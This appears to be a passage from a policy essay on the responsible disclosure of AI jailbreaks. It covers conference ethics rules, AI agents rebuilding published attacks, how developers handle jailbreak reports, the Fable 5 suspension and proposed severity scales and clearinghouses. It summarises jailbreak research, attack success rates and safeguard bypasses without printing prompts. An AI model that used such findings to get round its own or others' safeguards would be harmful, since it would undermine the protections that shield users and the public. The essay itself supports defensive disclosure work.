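Conferences could push researchers toward a common practice, because researchers need their papers accepted. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six computer security conferences in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised in 2026). USENIX Security asks for the most, requiring authors to include a titled ethics section, identify who could be affected, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the risks or list the ones that remain. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section from everyone but is less strict about its contents. ACM CCS requires one only when a paper raises ethical questions, and then refers authors to the USENIX rules. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors a sentence or two of guidance. All six reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply.

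These rules leave gaps for jailbreak research. Only USENIX Security and CCS list misuse as a topic for authors to address, and neither requires every paper to address it. Four of the conferences call for coordinated disclosure when authors find a vulnerability, but some developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programs, so an author could decide that the rule doesn't apply. Happe and Cito want authors to report safeguard bypasses to the model's provider as well.

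Other rules encourage researchers to release their attacks. Wang and colleagues cite the CCS open-science policy as their reason for sharing the materials needed to reproduce their findings. The same conference can therefore expect authors both to limit misuse and to hand over their attack. Wang and colleagues tried to do both by putting placeholders in the public templates and giving reviewers a password to the encrypted outputs. Reviewers could do more to resolve the conflict by accepting private access to the attack itself as meeting the open-science requirement.

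Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that hack on their own. Of these, 21 released their code and another six printed offensive prompts, half in total. Only four said they had withheld or restricted their code for safety reasons, and 23 did not say whether it was available. Nine bypassed a model's safeguards, but none of the nine mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. For three other papers, researchers contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had observed. The only team that found new vulnerabilities in ordinary software reported them to the vendors.

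These papers were about building hacking tools rather than jailbreaking, which limits what they show about jailbreak specialists. Getting past a model's refusals was a step in that work, and the researchers may not have considered it a finding. Happe and Cito could record only what researchers wrote down, so some may have sent a warning without mentioning it. Still, the results suggest that computer security researchers do not routinely report bypasses, even though their field invented coordinated disclosure.

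Seventy percent of the papers that released code or prompts discussed misuse, compared with 44 percent of the rest, so carelessness alone does not explain the releases. Across all 54 papers, 57 percent acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito doubt that the new 2026 rules will close this gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the risks. Most of the papers predate those rules, so it is too early to tell whether Happe and Cito are right.

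### How much delay withheld code buys

The argument over code rests on the assumption that rebuilding an attack takes time and skill. To test how much of each is still needed, Fang and colleagues had AI agents turn the 30 published attacks into working programs, which took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks but had only the text of the paper for the other eight.

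Those eight had an average success rate of 85.6 percent, compared with 90.0 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. The worst fell almost 12 points short of its published figure, and two did slightly better than theirs. For these attacks, the lack of public code would have delayed an attacker with similar agents by less than an hour and lowered the success rate by a few points on average.

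A smaller experiment offers more support for withholding code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the original code available and once from the paper's text alone. Average success fell from 86.3 to 66.5 percent without the code. Two of the attacks lost only about five percentage points, but the most complicated one lost nearly 49. The average probably overstates what code usually adds, because the team included attacks that had shown the largest gains when it rebuilt them with code. Still, withholding code seems to make an attack harder to reproduce when it depends on a lot of code, and to have very little effect when the attack is mostly a piece of text.

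None of the 30 attacks required access to a model's internals. Zou and colleagues' attack does, so these results don't show how much their decision to release code mattered. Fang and colleagues also compared the eight attacks rebuilt from text with the published results only on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. A faithful copy of an attack may fail against a newer model. One of the eight succeeded on 88 percent of requests to GPT-4 but on none to GPT-5.1. But the agents ran on commercial models from late 2025, and newer models are better at programming, so any delay from withholding code has probably shrunk since then.

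The experiment provides much less evidence about withholding prompts. The agents copied prompt templates from the papers, so they had the material that Wei and colleagues left out. Fang and colleagues did not test the agents on papers that omitted the prompts or described the method only in general terms. Either omission might slow an agent considerably, or the agent might write adequate prompts of its own. When the whole method fits in a sentence, as with the poems, withholding the prompts probably doesn't delay attackers much.

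Researchers who print their templates and withhold only the code therefore do little to prevent copying of most attacks of this kind, and they make their results harder to check. To slow copying, they have to withhold prompts and perhaps parts of the method, which reviewers and defenders most need to see. Private access for those readers is therefore more important than it was in 2023, when rebuilding an attack from a paper still took a person with the right skills.

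## Does warning the companies lead to a fix?

Researchers usually warn the companies before publishing, whether they publish everything or hold material back, and they assume that the warning does some good. A warning can help only if it reaches someone at the company who can act on it. Many companies have no channel for such warnings, and most companies whose reporting rules mention jailbreaks exclude them.

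### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's policy on its website, through search engines and on platforms that host bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 companies (36 percent). Another 115 had a channel but no rules on AI flaws, seven refused all reports about AI, and 46 gave at least some guidance on what to report.

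The researchers also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Companies readily accept reports of attacks that copy a model, such as the one Carlini's team reported to OpenAI. Google's stated reason is that models often contain "sensitive intellectual property". Google excludes jailbreaks partly because each one affects only "a user's own session". This is a good reason to discount the risk to other customers' data, but a weapons recipe can endanger people outside the session. Google also doubts that anyone can fully prevent jailbreaks, which is a more serious objection.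 OpenAI has similarly written that security problems in models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

Piao and colleagues could read only public policies, and they stopped collecting them in August 2025. A company may also accept more than its policy suggests. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed AI flaws even though its policy does not mention them. OpenAI and seven other companies excluded AI flaws from their main programs but accepted reports of them through a separate form or email address, without offering a reward.

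### What happened to two researchers' reports

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), Rivasseau of McGill University describes reporting one attack to three companies. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, but received no meaningful feedback. After finding no other channel at Anthropic for reporting jailbreaks, Rivasseau emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on the company's papers. One replied and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams.

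OpenAI received the report through its content-reporting form on May 20 and replied within days. Its support staff took a full transcript, thanked Rivasseau and forwarded the findings to the teams responsible. Google received two reports through Gemini's built-in reporting tool on the same day and never replied.

OpenAI's response was the best of the three, but Rivasseau does not report a fix by any of the companies or a date for one. Without a date, it is hard to set an embargo, because the researcher can't tell whether anyone is using the time to fix the problem. The poetry researchers, by contrast, got a reply from Anthropic and none from OpenAI. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the response a researcher gets depends heavily on which inbox receives the report and who reads it.

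Rich Barton-Cooper had less success with xAI. The company's bug bounty excludes "model issues" and directs people to a safety email address instead. In October 2025 he sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The following July, the company's newer Grok 4.5 was still easy to jailbreak. The company may have blocked his particular attack without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

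Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's record of a risk might later help someone prove negligence. But an understaffed safety team would produce the same silence, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these cases.

Even researchers with good connections to the companies can't count on a fix. Gleave's organization tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

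### What researchers give up when they join a program

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign an NDA. Researchers who are rejected or won't sign have no safe official way to report such a jailbreak.

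The NDAs can also still apply after a jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. A software embargo eventually ends, but under these terms a company can keep a finding secret indefinitely. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

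There is a reasonable case for keeping a jailbreak prompt secret, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before a company blocks it could cause serious harm. The danger may continue afterward, because a blocked prompt can still help an attacker write a new one. But these risks don't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, and they are an even weaker reason to stop the finder from warning other developers, whose users remain exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers full prompts and harmful answers but allows a general account after a fix or a set period. The agreement would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies.

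They also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

Google prefers to rely on the reporting tools inside its products because it believes jailbreaks need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, including a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Users can flag a particular answer but can't explain the method that produced it, so a universal jailbreak would look like one bad answer. Piao and colleagues nevertheless count Google among the nine companies that most actively support AI flaw reports, because it has detailed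 rules and rewards for other kinds of flaws.

### The Fable 5 report

Export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched them. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government then "became aware" of Amazon's report. Anthropic does not say who gave the government the report or whether Amazon had warned Anthropic first.

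On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order suspending access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models.

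Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these results, but at least one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, also thought the Amazon findings were minor. She argued that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work that programmers need from a coding model, as Willison (2026) reports.

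Anthropic still had to block the technique, so it worked with the government to train a new filter, which it reported stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had warned in an older report that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly and can be expensive or significantly reduce performance.

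The company had a fix for the reported jailbreak in less than three weeks. But its two newest models were offline and the government was involved, so most people who report a jailbreak can't expect the same speed. Rivasseau had written to Anthropic only weeks earlier and struggled to find anyone who would respond.

The consequences of a report also don't necessarily match the severity of the jailbreak. On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after the White House approved a wider launch, despite the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found. *Policy Pulse* called this "the same pattern" that had forced Fable 5 offline, though by Anthropic's account the Fable 5 jailbreak was much narrower. A researcher who reports to a government as well as a company can't easily predict what will follow. After June, companies have more reason to answer researchers quickly,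 but they may also have more reason to keep them under NDAs.

### The program and severity scale that followed

Anthropic opened a program on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it much more open than the weapons bounties. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The program pays nothing and does not cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons, which could be at least as dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference.

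Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft that Anthropic published rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has
- how many different hacking tasks it works on
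- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have rated as severe, but one that does so today rates zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would also rate at or near zero.

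Anthropic proposes to decide how to respond to each jailbreak report using a scale based partly on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. On that measure, a public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible way to measure immediate danger, but it could give a confidential report lower priority than a jailbreak posted online. Anthropic can raise a rating above the calculated level, for example when no fix is available soon, and it could use that discretion to avoid penalizing confidential reports.

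### Whether better reporting would fix more than one attack

A company with a fast, well-run reporting program may still block only the attack it was told about and leave the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

There is still some evidence that defenses build up over time. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a Mozilla program that collects AI flaws. Testers found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. Of the jailbreaks they already knew, 11 worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN has an interest in showing that its collection matters, and the counts don't measure how much of the improvement came from outside reports. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists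 bug bounties, filters and the developers' own testing among the investments that had improved defenses by January 2026.

A model may also resist known attacks because it has learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 11 known kinds of attack. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1 percent without attacks to 18.7 percent with them, but three systems gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked. Learned refusal of this kind is one possible explanation. A patch that works this way could fail once an attacker changed the wording enough.

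A report is more valuable when a company uses it to learn about a family of attacks than when the company uses it only to block one text. The main proposals for better reporting differ in how much they would help companies learn about these families.

Shayne Longpre and others argued in 2024 that good-faith research on AI security deserved legal protection, known as a safe harbor. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, widened the proposal to include shared systems for reporting and coordination. The accompanying paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, has 34 authors, including Carlini. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 percent of the others, though such a clause may not cover jailbreaks. Legal protection would let researchers retest a patched model with a reworded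 attack without risking a ban, though it would not itself fix the model.

**A shared reporting form.** For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs security research centers, had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. When researchers asked the team where to report a flaw that affected several developers, the answer was often several places with different forms. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

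Their tool, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and produces one report for all the recipients the researcher chooses. They released it on July 1 as a demonstration, with automatic delivery to only a few organizations. Researchers can also use it to report to the CERT Coordination Center. Experts there will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers, which would make jailbreaks easier to track if the center assigned them to jailbreaks.

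FLARE-AI could solve the problem of researchers warning one company but failing to reach others. It can't make the companies fix the underlying weakness, and they might all block only the prompt they were sent. Sending a working universal jailbreak to a dozen organizations also makes a leak more likely, so a researcher might do better to send everyone a summary and give the full method only to the affected developers.

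Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to accept reports all year, check who the reporters are and grade every jailbreak by the same criteria. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish. It would also host shared examples that developers could use to train their filters. Of everything in the proposal, these shared examples best address the objection about patches, because one company's report could help several others recognize related attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the public doesn't know how much they share.

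The participating companies would pay for the bounties, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't explain what would happen if one refused to join or ignored a report. They want the clearinghouse to publish how often researchers jailbreak each model and how long each developer takes to respond with a fix, which could embarrass a slow company without revealing any prompts. But a company could improve its figures by quickly blocking only the exact prompt in each report. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would need to retest each attack in new wording before recording it as fixed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list retesting among its duties.
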